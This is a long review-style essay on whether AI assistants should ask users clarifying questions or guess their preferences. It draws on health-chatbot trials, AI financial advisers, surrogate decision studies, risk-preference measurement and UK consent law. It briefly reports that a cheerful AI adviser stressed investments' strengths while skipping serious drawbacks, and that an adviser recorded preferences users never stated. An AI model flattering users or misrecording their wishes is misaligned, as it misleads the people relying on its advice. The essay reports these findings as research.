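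Missing details explain only part of that 26-point gap. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also misread some messages, and some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The researchers don't report how much of the gap came from missing details, and 30 conversations are too few to estimate it.

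Better questions might also have helped with the other 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users chose among them with little more success, and 39% of the conditions they listed were correct. A model that had asked about a stiff neck might have offered a shorter and more accurate list.

This is indirect evidence for asking, because Bean and colleagues didn't compare a model that asked questions with one that didn't. The participants were also pretending to be ill. Unlike real patients, they could have copied the whole scenario into the chat, but they had less reason to explain things carefully.

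The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated users, who named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Simulated users and people did well in different scenarios. This is a good reason to doubt that real patients would see the large gains Abbasian and colleagues found with artificial patient records.

Current models have more medical knowledge than the three in the study, which date from 2024. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, though, because those three already knew enough to name a relevant condition almost every time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that developers should separately test how a model handles a patient who hasn't yet worked out what to say, including whether it asks the key questions first.

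### Answers without questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested how four public chatbots answer very short health questions. They typed 222 common questions into each, nearly all in late 2024, and doctors reviewed the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The doctors judged 22% of Claude's answers problematic, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of GPT-4o's and 43% of Llama's. They considered 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o and for Llama.

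The most common fault was failing to ask for important information. Almost every answer lacked such questions, so the doctors counted this as a fault only when it made the answer worse than a qualified doctor's. For example, when asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o recommended plenty of fluids, such as soup or herbal tea, which are dangerous for young babies. It could have asked the child's age, or instead said that the advice didn't apply to babies.

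A warning like that is less useful when the right advice varies a lot. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to a question about bleeding during pregnancy, which can have very different causes in the first few weeks and the last few. An answer covering every stage would be long and probably frightening, but asking how many weeks pregnant the user is takes a few seconds.

The test was severe because the questions came from search-engine suggestions, contained almost no detail, and the chatbots could not get more. Only one doctor reviewed each answer. The results show that the chatbots often needed to ask for more information, but not whether they would have given good advice after receiving it.

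*CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots judge what care a patient needs, describes a related fault in newer models. Their long replies can mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and questions, leaving the patient unsure what to do first. The paper suggests that a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning may be a better response to a vague symptom.

It also cites a finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies. That figure is weaker than it sounds because, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), it comes from only four written cases, all about asthma attacks or a complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 replies recommended too little care.

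### An assistant that asks about symptoms

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google that tested whether people want a health assistant to ask questions. The 163 participants brought their own questions about health problems such as migraines, rashes and knee pain.

In the first study, ten people tried two versions of an assistant. One answered immediately and then asked questions. The other had instructions to ask between four and ten questions before it answered. Eight people preferred the second version, even though they had to wait at least four turns for an answer. Some said it felt more like talking to a doctor. All ten answered its questions, in conversations of 4 to 16 turns.

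In the second study, the assistant gave long answers and put its questions at the end or in the middle. Only one person in ten answered the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. Yet people said they liked the long answers.

In the final version, called the Wayfinding AI, the researchers put the AI's questions in the main conversation and its best answer so far in a column beside it. Users could read a useful answer immediately and watch it improve.

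In the last study, 130 people used the Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind it, for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, and Gemini did so in 8%. In direct comparisons, people preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored the conversation to them and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would use next time.

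These ratings don't show whether the answers were medically correct, whether people understood them, or whether anyone made a better decision about seeing a doctor. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure those outcomes, and they had told participants not to act on the answers. An assistant that asked four thoughtful questions and then mistook a heart attack for indigestion might also get high ratings. This is a serious worry because Zheng and colleagues found that people accept more faulty recommendations after answering questions.

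The researchers acknowledge that the last study also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the new layout. Because the Wayfinding AI showed an answer from the start, the study doesn't measure how long people will wait for one. The evidence on waiting comes from the ten people in the first study.

The Wayfinding AI's questions seemed to suit some topics better than others. People who wanted to know the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with it than with the ordinary model (5.0 turns against 3.3). For other topics, such as a diet or a vaccine, its conversations were no longer than the ordinary model's.

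### Questions before an appointment

A history-taking assistant collects information before a patient sees a doctor, so researchers can test it on real patients with less risk. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 2,069 participants, mostly patients and some caregivers, at two hospitals in western China. Before the consultation, a third of them talked to a chatbot called PreA on their own, and another third did so with help from staff. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the remaining third, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

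| | With PreA, no staff help | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot | 3.5 minutes | none |
| Time with the doctor | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Ease of communication (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Patients who used PreA spent about two minutes longer answering questions in total, while doctors saved over a minute per patient, even after the time they spent reading the report. This is probably a good trade, because patients at these hospitals waited more than half an hour on average, and a few questions are much less of a burden to someone who is waiting anyway.

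The trial offers no sign that the questions led to better treatment decisions. The researchers compared the notes that doctors wrote with and without PreA, and found no detectable difference in their histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Tao and colleagues treat this as reassuring, since it suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. One likely reason for the similarity is that specialists ask the important questions anyway. Good questions could matter more when a person uses a chatbot alone, because nobody else is there to ask what it missed.

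The higher ratings also call for some caution, because patients knew whether they had used PreA. The doctors' much higher opinion of PreA's reports isn't surprising, because the alternative report contained only two facts.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate system, Google's AMIE, in Boston. AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its next question. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarizes what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.

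One hundred patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Doctors watched in case a conversation became unsafe, but never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

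The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that talking to AMIE improved anyone's care. The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment, which makes it hard to know how well they would have done alone. The study also included only patients with a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency, and patients needed a computer to take part.

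Sorin and Klang (2026) note in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* that, of the 114 patients who started a chat, the researchers excluded two because a pregnancy or mental-health concern emerged. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records, so an assistant that relied on the records would have prepared the doctor to discuss the wrong problem.

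Sorin and Klang reviewed the evidence on AI systems that interview patients before appointments. They found reports of shorter consultations and more complete histories, but no proof that the systems helped doctors identify a patient's main problem more accurately. They also describe an experiment in which 20 family doctors invited patients to raise further concerns. When the doctors asked whether there was "something else", fewer of the patients' concerns went unaddressed than before, and visits took no longer.

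### Questions from a financial adviser

Many clients of financial advisers don't understand the options well enough to say what they prefer. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, using 60 people and AI advisers based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each participant read a short description of an imaginary investor and answered the adviser's questions as that investor. The description implied three preferences, such as wanting steady dividends or being willing to accept short-term losses, but didn't list them.

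The adviser kept asking questions until it judged it had covered everything on its list, which usually took about five minutes. The researchers then checked how many of the investor's preferences the adviser had identified, and had a human expert question other participants in the same way.

| Imaginary investor | AI advisers | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, interested in healthcare | 78% | 78% |
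| Cautious, wants regular income | 82% | 89% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 53% | 89% |
| Average | 70% | 85% |

Random guessing would have scored 50%. The expert's scores come from only nine conversations, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the difference for the risk-taking investor is large.

Both the participants and the AI adviser contributed to the failures. Some participants confused growth shares (in companies that investors expect to expand quickly) with value shares (which look cheap for what the company owns or earns). Others contradicted themselves, for example by asking for companies that sell non-essential goods and also for companies that hold up well in recessions, when people cut back on non-essential goods first. A good adviser would point out the conflict and ask which wish mattered more. The AI adviser sometimes recorded a preference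 that the participant had never expressed.

In the second stage, participants discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them as investments. The researchers scored each ranking's agreement with an expert's from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (same order). All participants had answered the questions, but one version of the adviser did not use their answers when discussing the companies.

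| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Ignored the answers | 0.11 |
| Used the answers | 0.31 |
| Used them, after identifying most preferences correctly | 0.48 |
| Used them, after failing to do so | −0.23 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser that misunderstands its client steers them towards the wrong investments. That is plausible, but the last two rows don't prove it, because the researchers didn't choose at random whose preferences the adviser would get wrong. The participants it misunderstood may have understood investing least, and might have ranked the companies badly with any adviser.

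The savings example shows how such harm could arise. Suppose an assistant asks when the user needs the $20,000 and records the wrong answer 47% of the time, as the AI advisers did with the risk-taking investor's preferences. If it trusts those records, 37% of all users will have their money put into shares and gain $1,000, while 14% will have it put into shares and lose $3,000. Users lose about $50 on average, whereas choosing the savings account without asking would have lost nothing. The proof that a free answer can't hurt on average assumes that the assistant knows how reliable the answer is.

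Participants rated the two advisers almost the same. On a scale from 1 to 7 for understanding their needs, they gave 5.8 to the adviser that ignored their answers and 5.7 to the one that used them. The only clear difference was that they thought the adviser that used their answers provided more of the financial information they needed.

In a separate comparison, the researchers gave two advisers different personalities. Participants ranked the companies less accurately with a cheerful, outgoing adviser than with a careful, more negative one (0.12 against 0.26), though with 31 people this difference could be due to chance. They were still more willing to use the cheerful adviser again. The cheerful adviser tended to emphasize an investment's strengths and skip serious drawbacks.

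The experiment offered only shares in individual companies, so a perfect score would show that the adviser had found the most suitable share, but not that the investor should have bought shares at all. The participants were also playing a part with no money at stake, and the model was small even for 2024, when the researchers ran the study. A current model might well notice more contradictions, but its users wouldn't necessarily be better at recognizing poor advice.

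### Better decisions or better ratings

Three of these studies included a comparison that bears on whether asking helps.

| Study | Comparison | Decisions | Users' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Assistant that asks, or one that rarely does | Not measured | More helpful and better tailored |
| Tao and colleagues | Chatbot interview before a visit, or none | No detectable change | Easier communication with the doctor |
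| Takayanagi and colleagues | Adviser that uses the answers, or one that ignores them | Better if the adviser understood the user | Almost no difference |

In the two health studies, asking questions improved people's opinions, but there was no evidence that it improved their decisions. In the financial study, using the answers seems to have improved some decisions without much effect on opinions. This contrast is probably due more to how the experiments were designed than to differences between health and finance. Everyone in the financial study answered questions, so everyone experienced an adviser taking an interest in them. In the health studies, either only some people answered questions, or people answered them with only one of the assistants.

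People may feel understood because an assistant asks them questions, whether or not it makes good use of the answers, which would explain all three results. If so, developers can't use satisfaction ratings to decide which questions are worth asking. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that asks no questions, one that asks questions but ignores the answers, or one that asks questions and uses the answers, and then have experts judge the decisions people make.

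There is still some support for asking in health, since the doctors who worked with Draelos and colleagues identified many answers that were problematic because the chatbot hadn't asked a question. But the doctors were judging what a chatbot should have asked, not whether patients would answer correctly and then follow the better advice. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that a lot can go wrong after the chatbot has the right answer.

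### How many questions people will answer

People in these studies answered a fair number of questions. Conversations with PreA averaged nine turns, and those in which the financial adviser asked its questions averaged about 16. The questions don't seem to have driven many patients away in the PreA trial, where 21 to 24 people dropped out of each group of about 710 after random assignment, whether or not the group used the chatbot.

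But all these people had set time aside. The patients were about to see a specialist, and the financial study paid participants by the hour. Someone who asks about a painkiller while making dinner may have much less patience. Sorin and Klang mention that people who helped develop another health chatbot had trouble controlling the conversation's length, a problem that a count of completed conversations would not reveal.

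None of these experiments varied both the number of questions and the seriousness of the decision, so it remains unclear whether people tolerate more questions when more is at stake. They might, because they have more to gain, but they might also be frightened or in pain and want an answer at once.

This gap matters more than you would expect from how little of the user's time a question takes. In the savings example, the answer about timing was worth $700. Suppose the assistant asks one more question before giving its recommendation, and 2% of users give up at that point and leave their money where it is. This lowers the average benefit by $14, so the extra question has to improve the advice by more than that. When more money is at stake, each user who gives up loses more.

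## Studies of guessed and stated preferences in medicine and investing

Whether an extra question is worth losing some users depends partly on how well the assistant could have guessed the answer. Researchers have done many checks of how well doctors, relatives and financial advisers guess what people want. They have also checked people's answers about themselves and found them less dependable than one might hope.

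### Relatives' guesses about treatment

If a patient is unconscious and left no instructions, doctors in most US states turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Researchers gave patients imaginary scenarios, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and asked whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. Each patient's surrogate separately predicted the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

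Neither of the two most popular remedies made surrogates more accurate. Surrogates whom patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, reports that discussing treatment seems to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but not more accurate.

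When surrogates predict someone's medical choices, they may partly be describing their own preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, then predicted what their partners would choose. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they themselves would. That may be reasonable, since couples can share values, but *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) concludes that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside, even though they believe they should follow their partner's.

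Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no exact chance of recovery, so the rule's score depends somewhat on which descriptions the researchers counted as hopeless.

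Despite the tie, the two methods may also give the wrong treatment to different people. In one survey that the paper cites, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule follows that majority, so it is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive, much as the travel tool in Park and colleagues' model failed the same budget travellers every time. A daughter who knows her father's religious convictions may recognize that he is an exception.

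### What doctors think patients want

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) collects evidence that doctors misjudge their patients' priorities. Doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. These are beliefs about patients in general, so they don't directly show how often doctors misjudge individual patients. But a doctor who thought that keeping their breast was a top priority for 71 patients in every 100 would be wrong about at least 64 of them.

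Doctors' mistakes about what patients want usually go unnoticed. Mulley and colleagues describe a 78-year-old woman with heart failure and breast cancer who dreads surgery but accepts her doctor's advice to have it. Afterwards, she learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, and she bitterly regrets the operation. The cancer diagnosis was correct and the surgery went well, so the hospital has no error to investigate.

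A simple question might not have helped her, because she had agreed to the surgery. Mulley and colleagues cite research in which patients chose differently once they understood the options. Among men with an enlarged prostate, 40% fewer wanted surgery after learning about the risk to their sex lives. In a Toronto trial of angina patients, 75% preferred surgical treatment under usual care, compared with 58% of those who had used a decision aid. So at least 17 in every 100 patients would have answered differently if they had known more.

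Two of the three authors have an interest in this conclusion. One received fees and royalties for decision aids, and another founded a group that develops them. Many more trials are now available to check the conclusion against.

### Informing people before asking them

A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or program that explains patients' options and helps them work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the medical research network Cochrane, combines 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement.

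People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. For instance, if 40% would make such a choice without an aid, 70% would do so with one. Only 21 of the trials measured this, and the reviewers have moderate confidence in the result. They are more confident that aids improve knowledge, by about 12 points out of 100.

The decision aids didn't reduce regret, but regret is an imprecise measure because patients see only how their own choice turned out. The review also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from asking people about their values, since decision aids give them information too.

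Consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer when doctors and patients used a decision aid together, but did not run longer when patients used one beforehand, on their own time.

An assistant can put some of this information in the question. For example, it can ask a saver "Would it matter if your $20,000 were worth $17,000 in April?" instead of "How much risk are you comfortable with?", which leaves the saver to imagine what is at stake.

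### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested turning their rule into a program that would use a patient's age, education, religion and other characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about their lives, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A *patient preference predictor* would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose.

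*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version based on a language model. Developers would train the model further on material the patient had produced, such as social media posts, so that its predictions reflected the patient and not just similar people.

Supporters argue that the present system works badly. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points to surrogates' poor accuracy and the stress of making a life-or-death decision for someone they love. Doctors often can't just choose the medically best treatment, because the best choice depends on the patient's values. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions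 people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises.

The main objection to the original predictor is that a person's treatment should follow from their own values, not from statistics about their race, age or income. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) sets out this objection and, as its title indicates, rejects the personalized version as well. If a patient wrote clearly about ventilators, a relative could read that without a model's help, but if the patient wrote only about football and work, a personalized model would have to infer a great deal from very little.

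The objection about values also applies to surrogates, whose guesses partly reflect their own wishes. Relying on a predictor that was clearly more accurate might respect the patient more than relying on a mistaken relative. Earp and colleagues consider their predictor technically feasible, but that does not show it is accurate. Researchers would need to compare its predictions with the answers of patients who can still speak, as they did with surrogates' guesses.

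An AI assistant's user can usually answer questions. The case for a predictor assumes someone who can't, so it supports guessing about a user only when asking is impossible or would take too long. For patients who can talk, Mulley and colleagues recommend that the doctor start with a provisional guess based on data about similar patients, then test it in conversation. They also warn that such data must come from people who are actually ill, because healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses are of doubtful value. Most of the surrogate studies have the same weakness.

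### Portfolios that follow the adviser

Doctors and relatives often guess what a patient wants because nobody has asked. Financial advisers usually have asked their clients, so researchers can see whether the answers affect the advice. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied records from four firms, covering more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients, and measured how much of each client's portfolio was in shares.

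Clients who reported the lowest tolerance for risk held 40% of their portfolios in shares on average, and those who reported the highest held 80%. But all the client characteristics in the data, including risk tolerance, age and time horizon, together explained only 12% of the variation between portfolios. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of risk-taking to one at the 75th raised the share of risky investments by 20 percentage points.

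To test whether clients had simply chosen advisers who thought as they did, the researchers looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from the old adviser's usual mix and towards the new one's. A client's attitude to risk is unlikely to change just because their adviser retires, so this is good evidence that the advisers were responsible for the mix.

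An earlier version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), reports that advisers collected clients' answers on "Know Your Client" forms at the start of the relationship. Clients with long time horizons held only about six percentage points more in shares than otherwise similar clients with short ones. Advice to the user with $20,000 and a possible house purchase in April should depend almost entirely on the time horizon. However, most accounts in the study were for retirement, and about nine in ten clients had a horizon of at least six years, so few clients were in that user's position.

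An adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of a client's portfolio. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that advisers typically invest their own money as they advise their clients to, trading often and preferring expensive funds. Many seem to have believed in the poor advice they gave, so removing their commissions might not have been enough to fix it. Advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than funds that adjust automatically to the investor's age, or an extra $300 a year on $20,000.

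An AI assistant may tend to give everyone the same recommendation, even though it has no portfolio of its own. Developers can test for this by changing only the date when a user needs the money and checking whether the advice changes.

### How well measures of risk preference agree

The advisers might have had some excuse for giving the answers little weight if those answers were unreliable. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 people complete six tasks that measure willingness to take risks with real money. The tasks included pumping up a simulated balloon, turning over cards and choosing between lotteries. Nobody was classified as a risk-seeker in the balloon task, but 79% of the same people were in the card game. Only 13% of participants got the same classification in all six tasks, compared with about 9% expected by chance.

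The tasks didn't even rank people consistently. Correlations between them ran from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in people's skill with numbers did not explain the inconsistency.

Asking people about their attitudes works better. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people who answered the same questions or did the same tasks more than once. For each kind of measure, the table gives the reliability (the share of the differences between people that isn't random error) and the average correlation with other measures of the same kind.

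| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Correlation within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | How often did you drink alcohol last week? | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Different kinds of measures of risk tolerance barely correlate with each other, at about 0.1 or less. This is a problem for an assistant that infers attitudes from habits. For example, it can learn very little from a user's photos of rock climbing about whether they could tolerate a fall in the value of their savings.

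Asking several questions helps. According to a standard formula in psychology, if one question has reliability r, then k similar questions together have

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, three questions with a reliability of 0.61 each would have a combined reliability of 0.82. Matching just one of those questions would take about five behavioural tasks with a reliability of 0.25 each. The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing, so three questions about investment losses should be more reliable together than one each about investing, driving and health.

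Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, extended this approach by combining 39 measures. As in the other studies, individual measures agreed poorly. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives their average correlations as 0.08 to 0.20 within each kind of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 between kinds. Yet Frey and colleagues found that a general willingness to take risks underlay many of the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that scores for this general factor had a test-retest reliability of 0.85 over six months among 109 people.

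So people seem to have a fairly stable attitude to risk, but one answer gives only a rough idea of it. According to a press release about both 2017 studies on idw, a German science news service, the general factor comes from what people report about their attitudes and habits, and the behavioural tasks contribute little to it. An assistant can't ask 39 sets of questions before recommending a savings account, but it could ask two or three over a year and combine the answers.

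These reliability figures are for attitudes to risk, so they don't show how often patients would change their minds about a ventilator. Mulley and colleagues point out that people with long-term conditions such as asthma revise their priorities as they try treatments, and that a serious diagnosis is likely to change what someone cares about. An assistant that stored a user's view of side effects before a cancer diagnosis should ask again after it.

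### Preferences formed while answering

People may answer inconsistently because they construct their preferences when someone asks. Pedroni and colleagues favour this explanation over the idea that people have definite preferences and report them inaccurately. If they are right, a saver who has never thought about losing money has no exact risk tolerance to report, and works one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

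This would explain why the form of a question matters so much. Pedroni and colleagues discuss *preference reversals*, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how they respond. Someone may choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. People focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they set a price. Rewording the same options can also change what people choose. To someone with $20,000, a possible loss of "15%" may feel different from one of "$3,000", even though the amounts are the same.

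The Canadian advisers' forms described each level of risk tolerance and gave examples of suitable investments. A client who ticked "low to moderate" was therefore also approving bonds and balanced funds, whether or not they had an opinion about them. About half of clients chose "moderate". Some may have had a moderate tolerance for risk, and others may have picked the middle option because it seemed safe.

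Frey and colleagues' stable general factor is evidence that people don't form all their preferences on the spot. A reasonable reading of the two studies is that people bring a broad attitude to a decision and work out the details when they have to. For example, someone can be cautious all their life and still not know whether they would give up 1% interest for instant access to their money.

If that is right, tests with simulated users leave out something important, because a simulated user always has a preference before the assistant asks. The assistant should find an existing preference as quickly as possible, but when the user still has to form one, a quick question may produce a flimsy answer, and it may be better to show the user the trade-off first, as a decision aid does. Questions about facts should usually be more reliable than questions about attitudes. The house-buyer may have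 forgotten when the sale completes, but rewording the question won't move the date from April to June.

However, constructed preferences are not a reason to guess. If a patient hasn't yet formed a view, a relative or a model can only predict the view the patient would form, which depends partly on who asks and how.

### Comparing guesses with answers

It is tempting to compare surrogates' 68% accuracy with a perfect score, but the researchers checked the guesses against patients' own answers, which may also be wrong. Suppose each patient has a wish they would settle on if they understood the situation and had time to think. Let a be the chance that their answer matches this wish, and g the chance that the surrogate's guess does. If their mistakes are independent and there are two options, then

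agreement between them = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g)

With agreement fixed at 68%, the less reliable patients' answers are, the more accurate surrogates must be. The middle column shows how often patients would give the same answer if asked again after forgetting their first reply.

| Patients' answers that match their settled wish | Patients who would repeat their answer | Surrogates' guesses that match it |
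|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 86% |

Asking the patient is therefore more accurate if patients repeat their own answers more often than surrogates guess them correctly. Researchers can test this by putting the same scenarios to the same patients twice, but a patient who misunderstands a treatment can give the same wrong answer both times. Mulley and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 90% of patients with stable heart disease wrongly believed that a procedure to open their arteries would reduce their risk of a heart attack. Asking them twice would have made that answer look reliable. If their relatives believed it too, the relatives' guesses would also have looked better than they were.

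When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, a user's answer is useful only if it is more accurate than the assistant's guess. If the guess is right 80% of the time and the answer 75%, the assistant should keep its guess even when the user contradicts it, so it has no reason to ask. Few users would accept that, and a designer who reached this conclusion should probably look for a better question first.

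A user's answer can help even when it is unreliable, if one mistake is much worse than the other. In the earlier savings example, asking had some value even when users' answers were less accurate than the assistant's guess. If wrongly choosing shares could ruin a house purchase, a doubtful "I might need it" is a good reason to avoid them.

In these studies, neither asking nor guessing is best for every kind of preference. Relatives seem to guess a patient's wishes no better than a crude rule based on what most people want, and doctors can be badly wrong about what most people want. The Canadian advisers' habits were no guide to a particular client's attitude to risk, so a single answer from that client, with a reliability of 0.61, would have been a better one. But uninformed answers about surgery can be wrong so often that a good statistical guess might be about as accurate. The decision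 aid trials suggest that helping patients give better answers is more promising than not asking them.

### When the guess would be right anyway

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates two parts of the standard that surrogates follow, the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that the decision should match that choice. A perfect predictor would answer only the factual question. The paper holds that doctors should respect the autonomy of adults who can decide for themselves and be guided by their wishes.

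A woman whose surgeon performs a mastectomy without asking has a serious complaint even if she would have chosen the operation, because the decision was hers to make. A saver has a similar but less serious complaint if an assistant moves $20,000 into exactly the right fund without permission. Few people would object in this way to being given a window seat they wanted, so the right to be asked seems to matter more as the consequences for a person's body, money or plans grow.

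This argument supports asking fewer questions than it may seem to. An assistant could infer everything from the user's records, explain its recommendation and ask permission to go ahead, which takes one question rather than the perhaps ten needed to find out what the user wants. But permission protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted many faulty recommendations with the relevant requirements in front of them.

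People can also want someone else to decide. Mulley and colleagues insist that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one and not feel inferior for asking. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about who makes a decision or what the decision is, and suggest letting people state in advance whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to choose for them. An assistant could similarly ask once which decisions its user wants to approve, such as any payment above $500.

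How much say people want in a decision can also change. In the Cochrane review, people who used a decision aid were 28% less likely to leave the decision to their clinician. Some who would otherwise have done so evidently wanted a say once they understood the options, so an assistant shouldn't treat "just decide for me" as permanent when the user said it before knowing what was at stake.

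## Professional rules, developers' rules and records of use

Doctors and investment advisers can't always accept "just decide for me" from a patient or client. UK doctors must consider which risks would matter to the particular patient. EU advisers can't recommend an investment to a client who withholds necessary information. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on when their models should ask, but these are voluntary and leave much more to the model's judgement.

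### What a doctor must find out

*Informed consent* is a patient's agreement to a treatment after learning about its risks and the alternatives. The leading UK case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this risk, although Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, her son was born with severe disabilities, and she won £5.25 million in damages.

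The doctor did not routinely discuss the risk, explaining that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. But if the information would have changed their decision, that was a strong reason to give it to them.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would. A 1% chance of numb fingertips may not trouble most people, but a doctor who knows the patient plays the violin for a living should mention it.

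That duty is mainly to inform patients, but it is hard to fulfil without asking them questions. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, requires them in *Decision making and consent* (2020) to try to find out what matters to each patient. The judges in *Montgomery* also rejected the idea that a doctor can wait for the patient to ask, because the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it.

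The duty has exceptions. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and they can withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. Patients can also choose not to hear about the risks, so someone who wants the doctor to decide can still have the treatment.

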